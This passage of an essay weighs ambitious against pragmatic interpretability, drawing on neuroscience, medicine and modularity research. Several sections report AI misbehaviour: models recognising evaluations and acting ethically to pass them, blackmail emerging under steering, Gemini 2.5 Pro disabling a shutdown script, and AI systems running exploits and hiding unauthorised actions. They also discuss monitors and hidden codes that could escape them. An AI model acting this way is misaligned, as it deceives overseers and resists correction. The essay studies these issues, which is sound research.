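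Interpretability researchers are well placed to run the better experiments, because they can give a network any input. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a single sum to work out, they did roughly what Jonas and Kording recommend. Olah has also argued that people who study artificial networks have large advantages over neuroscientists. But several of the field's basic methods closely resemble those in the table, and each can produce a misleading result like the Donkey Kong transistor. Researchers switch off parts of a network, look for the inputs that most excite a neuron, and summarise activity with a smaller set of patterns.

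### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Neuroscientists have long wanted a map of a brain as complete as the map of the 6502. They have had most of one for the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, when John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues described the connections among its 302 neurons by photographing thin slices of worm with an electron microscope and following each neuron from slice to slice. Varshney, Chen and colleagues reported in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) that this map still had a major gap among the neurons of the ventral cord, which runs along the worm's belly. They thought a wiring diagram was probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but might not be sufficient.

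In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues measured how well the wiring predicts what neurons do. They engineered worms in which light could activate any chosen neuron and a fluorescent marker showed which neurons were active. They held each worm still, stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds and watched the rest. Using 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6 per cent, activating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second.

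Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to affect each other than neurons several steps apart in the wiring. But many directly connected pairs showed no effect, and some pairs showed strong effects where the wiring predicted almost none. Randi and colleagues also used the wiring to simulate the network and predict the size of every response. Their predictions were worse than guessing the average response for every pair.

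One problem is that the map doesn't show how strong a connection is, and often doesn't show whether it excites or inhibits. These properties are the worm's equivalent of the radio's adjustable parts. But the fit stayed poor when Randi and colleagues chose the strengths and signs that best matched their measurements, because some signals don't travel along the wiring. A neuron called RID releases small protein-like molecules that drift to other neurons. Activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that should not have responded, according to the wiring. In mutant worms with a defect in releasing such molecules, the responses shrank or disappeared. Another 53 pairs of neurons seemed to communicate only through such molecules.

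The size of the mismatch is uncertain. The engineered worms were much less active than ordinary ones, and the simulation's assumptions about timing and other details may be wrong.

A wiring diagram has been more useful for the fruit fly. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fly's brain, with nearly 140,000 neurons and about 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simple simulation from it, using only the connections and a prediction of which chemical each neuron releases. When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the simulation correctly identified neurons that respond to taste and that a fly needs to start feeding. They also used it to predict which neurons would drive the movements of feeding, and confirmed the prediction by using light to activate those neurons in live flies.

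The success in the fly and the failure in the worm are not directly comparable, because Shiu and colleagues studied short routes from a sense to a movement, while Randi and colleagues tried to predict the responses of thousands of pairs of neurons. Signals that drift between neurons may also matter more in an animal as small as a worm. But the fly results are good evidence that connections can be enough to answer some questions, even when a model leaves out most of the biology.

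Researchers can therefore simulate a whole brain in simplified form, but a realistic simulation is still a long way off. Shiu and colleagues simulated all the neurons in their version of the map, but every neuron followed the same simplified rule. Modellers of the worm are still working on parts of its network. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, published in December 2025, covers a core set of neurons involved in moving forwards and backwards, and compares its simulated responses with those measured by Randi and colleagues.

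Interpretability researchers don't face the worm researchers' problem, because a network's weights include the strength and sign of every connection and no signal travels outside those connections. The chip is the closer comparison, because Jonas and Kording also had complete data. They lacked a method for turning it into an explanation.

### A salmon and a random network

Another way to test a method is to use it where there is nothing to find. In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A common analysis found spots in the salmon that seemed to respond.

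A brain scan tests thousands of small volumes separately, so, as in a genome-wide study, some will pass by chance in any animal, alive or dead. The spots disappeared when Bennett and colleagues made the standard correction for testing so many volumes. *Go Figure* (2025), a paper about images in neuroscience, reports that many readers missed this because the study's only figure showed the uncorrected result. It also reports a successful repeat of the experiment with a new salmon.

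*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, and that it is harder to fix there. The AI equivalent of a dead salmon is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The paper describes an experiment that trained a linear probe on each layer of the language model BERT to tell whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. At every layer, the probe did much better than guessing. Most people would take this as evidence that BERT had learned to represent opinions.

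They then repeated the whole procedure on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. To compare the two, they calculated

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that do at least as well}}{1 + \text{number of random networks}}$$

If 3 of the 100 random networks match the trained one, for example, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. At the usual threshold of 0.05, no layer of the trained BERT was distinguishable from the random copies, although the later layers showed an upward trend. In a second experiment, on parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable.

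Random networks do so well because they don't destroy the information in their input. A random network still turns the word "awful" into a consistent pattern of numbers, and a probe can learn to recognise the pattern. Correcting for the number of tests doesn't remove this effect, because the pattern does contain the information. The mistake is crediting that to training. The probe's accuracy is not evidence that BERT represents opinions, though it may well do so.

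In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test on sparse autoencoders. (A transformer is the type of network behind most language models.) They compared trained Pythia models, which had between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, to several random versions of each. One version was the model before any training. Another had its trained weights replaced with random numbers of a similar size. As a control, they also fed a trained model new random numbers for every word, so a repeated word was represented by different numbers each time.

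For each version, they trained autoencoders on individual layers and picked 100 features at random from each. A language model read passages that activated a feature and wrote a short description of it. It then used the description to judge whether the words marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. Researchers often use scores on this kind of task to measure how interpretable a dictionary is.

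In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Only the control scored close to chance, which supports the idea that a random network can reflect structure already in its input, as long as each word is represented the same way each time it appears. The gap between trained and random was wider in some of the smaller models. Other researchers had already found that similar scores distinguished trained from random single-layer networks, and that autoencoders did much better on networks trained to play chess than on random ones.

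The features of the random and trained networks differed more than their scores did. In random networks, a typical feature responded to one word or part of a word, such as "trainers" or "papers". One responded to "Stark" in the names of the town Starkville, the company Stark Raving Solutions and the film character Tony Stark. The language model described this feature as nouns for people or things that have authority over something. In the trained network, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these features still had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues conclude that autoencoders may well find learned features in trained models, but that a high average score doesn't prove that they do.

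This weakens one kind of evidence that Olah and Jermyn defend, a pattern too detailed to be noise. Such a pattern must have a source, but in a language model that source may be the language itself. A feature for "trainers", for example, is real but would also have appeared in an untrained network.

### Known features

Testing a method on random networks can reveal false discoveries, but it can't show whether the method finds what is really there. That requires a system with known contents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made one by choosing 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and adding together about 20 at a time. This is a larger version of the toy network that stored cat, car and bridge in two neurons. They then trained four leading autoencoder designs on it, setting the correct dictionary size and number of active features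 for each.

When all the features were equally common, one design found 99.9 per cent of them. The other three found almost none, although they reproduced about 67 per cent of the variation in the data. One of the three found only 3 of 3,200 features. In a more realistic test, with some features far more common than others, all four designs reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation. The best found 43 per cent of the features and the others found between 7 and 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones. A rare and dangerous behaviour may therefore be hard to find in the dictionary.

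These features were independent of each other, unlike those in a real network, and Korznikov and colleagues expect more realistic data to be even harder. The test also relies on the assumption that features are directions, so it can't show what happens if they aren't.

The second half of the study used real activations from Google's Gemma-2-2B to compare ordinary autoencoders with deliberately restricted ones. In one version, every direction in the dictionary had to stay close to a random starting point. These near-random dictionaries scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. They also worked as well or better for editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French.

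However, the near-random dictionaries are less random than they sound. Each direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A direction that combines 0.8 of its starting point with 0.6 of a real feature meets this requirement, and has a similarity of about 0.6 to the real feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the constrained autoencoders could still learn directions much closer to real features than chance would produce.

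A stricter version, in which the directions were random and could not move, is more informative. With one design, the share of variation reproduced fell from 0.85 to 0.58. With another, the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. But in a test of whether a single feature could identify, for example, a person's profession or the language of a text, the frozen dictionary scored 0.70, the same as the ordinary one. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance. Good scores on reproduction and editing seem to be weak evidence that a dictionary has found real features, and a good score on the single-feature test is hardly evidence at all.

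Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a verdict on autoencoders themselves. They didn't test the type of dictionary that Anthropic used on Haiku. Still, swapping Paris for Tokyo is uncomfortably similar to swapping Texas for California. The Texas experiment is better evidence in one respect, because Lindsey and colleagues chose the features by their meaning, while in the editing test an automatic search picks whichever features work best.

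### Known algorithms

Knowing a network's features is still less than knowing its algorithm, and for the 6502 we know the algorithm. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind published Tracr, which translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers can apply an interpretability method to such a network and check the result against the program. Translated networks are much tidier than trained ones, so a method that succeeds on them may still fail on a language model. In 2024 Rohan Gupta and colleagues released InterpBench, a collection of networks trained to follow known algorithms so that their weights would look more realistic.

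Amodei described a trial in which one team put a flaw into a model and other teams looked for it. The model was far more realistic, but much less was known about how it worked, because the organisers understood only the flaw they had added. They could count the teams that found the flaw, but they could not check everything else those teams believed they had found.

The better people understand a test system, the less it tends to resemble the system they care about. A method's success on a small, tidy network is therefore limited evidence that it will work on that system. But if the method fails on the small network, that is a serious warning, because, as Lazebnik argued about the radio, an approach that struggles with a simple system is unlikely to do better with a complicated one.

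### What a claimed mechanism should survive

Large networks may still be possible to understand, but the argument from neuroscience gives us some questions to ask when someone claims to have found a mechanism. A few of the results from earlier sections hold up quite well under these questions.

Researchers can check whether the same method would find the result in a random network, but which parts to randomise depends on the claim. To test the claim that training taught a network about opinions, they could keep the layer that turns words into numbers unchanged and randomise the rest, to check whether the words alone explain the result. To test the claim that a particular layer produces the result, they could randomise only that layer.

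One test of a description is whether it holds for a behaviour that nobody used to find it. The description of the Donkey Kong transistor fails, because trying a fourth game would show that it is wrong. The one for Haiku's feature for adding 6 and 9 does much better. That feature was also active in a journal citation, and changing it there changed the year as the description implied.

**Does an intervention do what the description predicts, and little else?** Haiku's "unknown name" features partly failed this test, because turning them on didn't stop the model from answering about Michael Jordan. A large enough change will disrupt almost anything, so it helps to compare the intervention with an equally large change in a random direction.

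One standard Jonas and Kording mention for understanding part of a brain is to describe its inputs and outputs so well that an artificial component could replace it. The handmade curve detectors in InceptionV1 come close to meeting this standard. No one could build an adder from a description of a lesion or a brightness response.

Olah and Jermyn might object that such strict standards would hold back a young field. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. This is reasonable as long as people don't later treat the hypotheses as findings. The extra work is a weaker reason to relax the standards. If a trained network beats all of 20 random ones, $p$ is 1/21, which is below 0.05, and several of the controls don't require training a new model.

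## The argument from medicine: partial knowledge can be enough

Doctors prescribed aspirin for more than 70 years before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They knew from experience that it worked, and for most patients that was enough. Some interpretability researchers now take a similar view. They call their approach pragmatic interpretability, and they aim for partial knowledge of a network's insides that demonstrably helps with a stated task, whereas ambitious interpretability aims for a full or nearly full account of the network's mechanisms. The pragmatists argue mainly from recent experience with AI, so the comparisons with medicine and biology below are not theirs.

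### Google DeepMind's change of direction

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team was disappointed with the field's progress, including its own. Feature dictionaries still reproduced activations with significant errors, which showed no sign of going away. Networks tended to compensate when a researcher removed a part. Most existing methods also struggled with models that reason at length and use tools, because everything such a model writes feeds back into what it does next.

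Newer models had meanwhile become more interesting to study because, unlike earlier models, they showed hints of scheming, cheating on their tasks and noticing when they were being tested. Nanda and colleagues still regard full reverse-engineering as one bet among several. Earlier in 2025, the interviewer Robert Wiblin had put Nanda's view more bluntly, writing that the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead.

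The team now starts from a long-term goal, such as getting future models to behave the same way in tests as in real use. It then picks a proxy task, something measurable today that would count as progress towards the goal, and tries the simplest methods first.

The team's main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of such behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey and his colleagues there tried to suppress this recognition. They recorded the model's activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user, and took the difference, which researchers call a steering vector. In a toy network with two neurons, if the activations are (3, 1) for the test and (1, 2) for the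 real user, the steering vector is (2, −1). Subtracting it from the activations during an evaluation should make the network behave more as it would with a real user. On Sonnet 4.5 this partly worked, and misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8 per cent.

Lindsey's team had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this one subtraction. Nanda and colleagues think this shows how far partial understanding can go. The 8 per cent figure is less certain. The true rate could be higher, because the vector only partly suppressed the recognition, or lower, because changing a model's activations can itself cause odd behaviour. Nanda and colleagues call this a core difficulty. But Anthropic did learn that 0 per cent was wrong, and knowing that a test has stopped working is useful even if nobody knows the right answer.

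### What sparse autoencoders were good for

The team's enthusiasm for practical tasks came partly from a frustrating year with sparse autoencoders. In early 2024 the team worked on making the autoencoders reproduce activations more accurately with the same number of active features. Accuracy improved, but nobody knew what the improvement would allow them to do. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the announcement, Nanda (2025) admitted to having learned little from those months.

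They learned more when they tried to use the dictionaries for practical tasks. They had predicted that a classifier built on a few interpretable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but it mostly didn't. The dictionaries also worked poorly for unlearning, which means making a model forget selected knowledge. These results, together with the disappointing ones on harmful requests, explain why the team gave autoencoders a lower priority in 2025.

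Autoencoders did better when researchers didn't know what they were looking for, though they weren't the only method that worked. In the trial that Amodei mentioned, four teams searched a model for a hidden objective. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights March 25*, a newsletter issue, reports that two teams with autoencoders quickly found features related to the objective. A third team had no autoencoder features but could search the training data and write the opening words of the model's answers. It found the objective by starting an answer with a private note about something the model should remember not to mention. The fourth team could only use the model as an ordinary customer would, and it failed.

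The simplest method sometimes doesn't require looking inside the model. In another experiment, Nanda and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of mathematics problems and told it that it would be shut down before it finished them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like an attempt at self-preservation. The team read its written reasoning and found confusion about which instruction should take precedence. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. A full account of the circuits involved would have added little for anyone deciding whether the behavior was a cause for concern.

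### Anthropic's turn to monitoring

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change over the following year. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team said its main aim had long been to understand neural networks fully. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that models are getting harder to monitor from the outside. Developers can often catch problems by reading a model's written reasoning, but only if the model writes down what matters. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems,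 and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

Tools that turn activations into text could help with both monitoring and investigations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one that uses two copies of the model under study:

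1. The first copy receives an activation, a long list of numbers, and writes a description of it.
2. The second copy receives only the description and tries to reproduce the numbers.
3. Training rewards both copies when the reproduced numbers are close to the originals.

The second copy can't work from a vague description, so the first has to put information into its text. But the training doesn't reward true or even readable text. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code in which a remark about the weather stands for the user's age.

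The text reads like a plausible account of what the model is representing. On three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative during training. For example, they revealed a user's occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they revealed cases where the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output, and the team supported these findings with other methods. On a benchmark of deliberately misaligned models, AI agents investigated better with this tool than without it. It would help to test the tool on a network with random weights, the control that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends for other methods.

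Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

### Proteins without the folding

Using one opaque model to describe another may seem like a step backwards. Biologists have nevertheless found an opaque predictor extremely useful.

A protein's chain of amino acids folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. By the early 1960s, Christian Anfinsen and colleagues had unfolded an enzyme in a test tube and found that it refolded and worked again, which suggested that the sequence of amino acids alone determines the shape. How a protein finds that shape is harder to explain. If each of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, the chain would have $3^{100}$ possible shapes, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$. Trying them all at ten trillion a second would take more than $10^{27}$ years,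 but many proteins fold in less than a second. In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal concluded that they must follow some route instead of searching at random.

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape but not the steps by which it folds. It learned from roughly 170,000 known structures and from comparisons between related proteins in different species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a change in the other, so the sequences contain clues to the shape. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 entered a contest called CASP, whose organisers keep newly measured structures secret until the predictions are in. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, which is close to the accuracy expected of laboratory measurements.

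In 2022 Carlos Outeiral, Daniel Nissley and Charlotte Deane tested whether leading structure predictors had also learned how proteins fold. The programs were worse at predicting folding pathways than a trivial method that used features such as chain length. This matters little to a chemist who needs a protein's shape to design a drug that fits it, but a great deal to someone studying a disease in which proteins fold wrongly. AlphaFold can also give a nearly normal structure for a protein with a mutation that stops it from folding properly.

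Accurate prediction can be enough for some questions. But biologists trust AlphaFold largely because they can compare its predictions with structures measured in other ways. Descriptions of activations can't be checked like this, because nobody can measure the correct description. Reconstructing an activation accurately from a text description shows that the text contains information about the activation, but not that the description is true.

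The benchmark of misaligned models is the closest thing Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have to CASP, because the organisers know which flaws they planted. But a real model may have flaws that nobody thought to plant. Biologists would have the same problem if they could check AlphaFold only on proteins they had designed themselves.

### Lemons, limes and guinea pigs

Scurvy supports the pragmatists' case, up to a point. It killed enormous numbers of sailors on long voyages. In May 1747 James Lind, the surgeon of HMS *Salisbury*, chose twelve sailors with similar symptoms and gave them the same basic diet. He divided them into pairs and gave each pair a different daily treatment: cider, dilute sulphuric acid, vinegar, sea water, a paste of garlic and mustard seed, or two oranges and a lemon. The fruit ran out after six days, but by then one of the two sailors eating it was fit for duty and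 the other was well enough to nurse the rest. Of the others, only the pair drinking cider improved noticeably.

Lind had found the cure for scurvy without knowing its cause. He thought that damp air brought on the disease by blocking perspiration, and he recommended preserving lemon juice by heating it until it thickened, which destroys much of the vitamin C. The Royal Navy didn't issue lemon juice routinely until 1795, after which scurvy became rare on its ships.

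In the 1860s the Navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to limes from the British West Indies. Many people thought the acid in the juice prevented scurvy, and limes are at least as acidic as lemons, so the change seemed harmless. But the ration had little margin for error. An ounce of fresh lemon juice contains about 12 milligrams of vitamin C, and a sailor needs about 10 a day to avoid scurvy. If lime juice was a quarter as effective, an ounce provided about 3 milligrams, and exposure to air and copper pipes destroyed much of that.

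For some years almost nobody noticed, because steamships had made voyages shorter and sailors usually reached fresh food before they fell ill. Then scurvy struck an 1875 British Arctic expedition that had taken lime juice. Some doctors lost faith in citrus and blamed tainted tinned meat instead. The senior doctor on Robert Falcon Scott's first Antarctic expedition held this theory, and scurvy broke out there too.

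Guinea pigs helped solve the puzzle. In 1907 Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, who were studying another disease, beriberi, fed guinea pigs grain and found they developed scurvy. This was lucky, because guinea pigs are among the few animals that can't make their own vitamin C. Researchers could now test how well any food prevented scurvy. In 1918 Harriette Chick and colleagues used the method to show that fresh lime juice was only about a quarter as effective as lemon juice, and that preserved lime juice was nearly useless. Chemists didn't identify vitamin C until 1932.

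Waiting to understand the chemistry would have been a terrible mistake, since lemon juice protected the Navy's sailors from scurvy for about 70 years without that understanding. But because nobody knew why lemons worked, nobody could tell that replacing them with limes was dangerous. A steering vector or a monitor could fail in the same way when a developer trains a new model. The new model may look similar in every way people think matters, and easy tests may not reveal that the tool has stopped working, just as short voyages did not reveal the problem with limes.

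Chick and colleagues explained the failure 14 years before anyone identified the vitamin, because they had a good test. This supports the view of Nanda and colleagues that researchers should measure whether a method works before worrying about a complete theory. The history also gives their critics some support. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories, and that demanding a practical payoff can discourage important science. Holst and Frølich had a practical aim, but their finding was useful for a different disease.

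### Heart drugs that did what doctors wanted

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) illustrates the opposite mistake. Doctors had a plausible explanation and a treatment that corrected the supposed cause. Heart attack survivors who had frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Certain drugs suppressed the extra beats, so doctors prescribed them widely in the 1980s, hoping to prevent deaths.

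CAST began in 1987. The organisers first gave patients the drugs openly and kept only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80 per cent. They then assigned these patients at random to continue with the drug or switch to a placebo. If suppressing the beats prevented deaths, this design should have made it easy to see. For two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, these were the results after an average of ten months:

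| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from abnormal heart rhythms | 43 | 16 |
| Other deaths from heart disease | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is roughly one extra death for every 21 people on the drugs. The organisers stopped this part of the trial in 1989 and continued with a third drug, moricizine. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died, compared with 3 of 660 who weren't taking it, and they stopped that part too.

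The drugs slow the electrical signals that spread through the heart. In muscle damaged by a heart attack, a slower signal can travel in a loop and keep setting off new beats, which is probably how the drugs killed people. They suppressed the extra beats that were a sign of danger, but made the danger worse.

Measures of evaluation awareness could mislead people in the same way. Nanda and colleagues report that several steering vectors completely stopped Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning that it was in a test, but did not bring out the blackmail that another vector did. Anyone counting only the mentions would have thought all these vectors worked equally well. They also describe a lie detector that catches only models that openly write "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark of such models but fail on a careful liar. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises the whole approach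 of judging interpretability by a chosen measure of performance. CAST shows why that worry is reasonable, though the remedy in medicine was to use a better measure, deaths.

AI developers can't always use the equivalent of deaths, because the outcomes they fear most are rare or too dangerous to allow. Rarity alone is manageable. If a model does something dangerous with probability $p$ in each conversation, the chance of seeing nothing wrong in $n$ conversations is

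$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

which falls to 5 per cent when $n$ is about $3/p$. To be fairly confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than one conversation in 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 clean ones. That is a lot for a hospital but not for an AI company. The calculation assumes, however, that the model behaves in the test as it would in real use. A patient's heart can't tell that it is in a trial, but Sonnet 4.5 often could.

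### The ambitious reply

Supporters of ambitious interpretability think partial tools are most likely to fail here. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) argues that a fix nobody understands may stop working without warning. Gao compares it to repairing a program by switching settings on and off until the fault goes away. Future models will probably differ a great deal from current ones, and someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of knowing which differences will break it. Understanding also helps when several explanations predict the same outward behaviour, such as when a model might be scheming.

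Gao, who works at OpenAI, also disputes that the ambitious programme has made no measurable progress. In 2022 researchers traced how a small language model predicts which of two people in a sentence should receive something. Their circuit involved more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. By training new models with far fewer connections, Gao and colleagues can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But these models are custom-built, and Gao accepts that the method can't itself scale to the leading ones. Every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding that Gao's field can devise.

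A commenter on Gao's post doubted that full understanding is attainable. To answer a question about a model with certainty, researchers would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the network that might change the answer. If they settle for less than certainty, it isn't clear how their aim differs from the pragmatic one. Another commenter defended Gao by pointing out that once developers optimise against a warning signal, they give the model an incentive to hide whatever sets it off. Deeper understanding might be harder to hide from, and would give developers more ways to fix the cause.

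The history of scurvy supports Gao's point about new models, since someone who knew about vitamin C could have checked the limes before sending them to sea. But it also suggests an easier precaution, which is to test every tool again on every new model, as Chick did with every juice. Gao's argument is strongest for deceptive models, where this precaution helps much less because the model may defeat the test itself.

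Even so, ambitious research would not necessarily catch the deception. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda rejects the argument that, because a model can fake its behaviour more easily than its thoughts, developers must rely on interpretability. Nanda once accepted this argument, but now thinks it applies a stricter standard to behavioural evidence than to evidence from a model's internals. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, agrees that looking inside a model works better for finding a problem than for ruling one out.

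CAST also raises a problem for the ambitious side. Cardiologists knew that the drugs blocked sodium channels and had a sensible account of how extra beats could turn into a fatal rhythm, but their knowledge was incomplete and they didn't foresee the deaths. Ambitious interpretability will also have incomplete knowledge until it is finished, so its findings need the same practical tests as everyone else's. Nanda and colleagues ask for such tests, and say they would welcome a complicated method from the ambitious side if it verifiably worked.

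The ambitious case has become stronger since Gao made it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that individual neurons are far easier to understand than researchers had thought, and that the prospects for a full account are also better. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of neurons in a large open model. Given only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random passages with 95 per cent accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description undid 73 per cent of the damage caused by removing the neuron, counting only damage that the method could in principle repair.

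Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, gave neurons the kind of practical test that Nanda's team recommends. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviour. Like sparse autoencoders before them, they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped show that most of the unlearning methods the researchers tried seemed to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it, a failure that a good score on a forgetting test would conceal.

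These results don't yet resolve the worry about unfamiliar situations. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether the neuron descriptions would still hold for nonsense text, for patterns a model must learn within a single prompt, and for prompts designed to defeat the model's safeguards. Both camps could run those tests on the same model, and the pragmatists should run them on their simpler tools too.

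## Whether neural networks divide into natural parts

Testing a description of a neuron assumes that a neuron is a sensible thing to describe. Olah's case for interpretability depends on networks having parts that people can study largely one at a time, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that such parts exist. They all agree that a network consists of weights and neurons, but disagree about whether anyone can learn much from one part without considering most of the others.

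### Rooms, cubicles and watches

Optimists need neural networks to have a property that Herbert Simon called near-decomposability. A system is nearly decomposable if the parts within each subsystem affect each other strongly, while the subsystems affect each other only weakly.

Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose one room has two equal cubicles at 10 and 30 degrees, and the room next door has two at 14 and 22. After a few hours, both cubicles in the first room are at about 20 degrees and both in the second are at about 18. After a few days, the whole building is at 19. Predicting the first few hours in one room doesn't require measuring the other room, and predicting the next few days requires only one temperature reading per room.

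If networks are like this, a researcher can explain one circuit while treating the rest of the network as fixed, and then explain how circuits combine without going back to their details.

Simon thought that most complex systems in nature are nearly decomposable, and he explained why with a parable. Two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, make watches with 1,000 parts each, and customers keep phoning them. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger group, and joins ten larger groups into a watch, so he loses only the group he is working on when a customer calls.

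Suppose that each time a watchmaker adds a part, there is a 1 per cent chance of a call. To add $n$ parts in a row without a call, a watchmaker needs on average

$$\frac{0.99^{-n} - 1}{0.01}$$

attempts at adding a part. Tempus has to add 1,000 in a row, which takes about 2.3 million attempts. Hora has to complete 111 groups of ten, and each takes about 10.6 attempts, or roughly 1,170 in total. Hora is therefore about 2,000 times as fast. (Simon's rougher arithmetic gave 4,000.) Simon concluded that complex things evolve much faster when there are stable intermediate forms, so most of the complex things we see should contain them.

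This argument doesn't apply to neural networks, because nothing in training corresponds to the phone calls. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, computes whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the network's error, and adjusts all the weights at once. A half-trained network keeps most of its gains whether or not it has separate parts.

Another of Simon's examples is closer to how neural networks are trained. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a thief who tries combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500. Gradient descent gets similar but weaker feedback on every weight. But the best setting for one weight depends on the others, so training can quickly find a combination that works without finding one that divides into parts.

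### What makes a system modular

In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon found a different cause of modularity. They evolved small logic circuits on a computer by making random changes and keeping the circuits that performed best. One goal was to switch the output on when exactly one of the inputs X and Y was on and exactly one of Z and W was on. When this goal stayed fixed, the evolved circuits worked but were tangled. Kashtan and Alon then changed the goal every 20 generations, switching the "and" between the two conditions to "or" and back. The circuits became modular, with one part comparing X and Y, another comparing Z and W, and a third combining the results. A modular circuit can adapt to the new goal by changing only the last part, while a tangled one may need changes throughout. Kashtan and Alon found similar results for small neural networks. When they stopped changing the goal, the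 modularity tended to decay.

*Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (2019) lists other conditions that have produced modularity in simulations, including a penalty for each connection and noise in how genes translate into a network. Another is the need to keep one pattern of activity from interfering with another. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010) simulated organisms that had to acquire new patterns of gene activity while keeping the old ones, as a plant does when the same genes build both roots and leaves.

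This last condition seems the closest to a language model's situation. The goal of predicting the next token never changes during training, so Kashtan and Alon's condition doesn't obviously apply. But one set of weights has to handle French poetry, tax law and computer code without one interfering with another.

Direct evidence from trained networks is modest. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) describes small image classifiers from which researchers removed the weakest weights towards the end of training. An algorithm then divided each network into groups of neurons with strong connections within groups and weak ones between them. The networks were often more modular than about 99.7 per cent of random networks with the same number and sizes of weights. Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off neurons, made networks much more modular. *Modular connectivity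 in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reported that a training penalty modelled on noise also produces modules.

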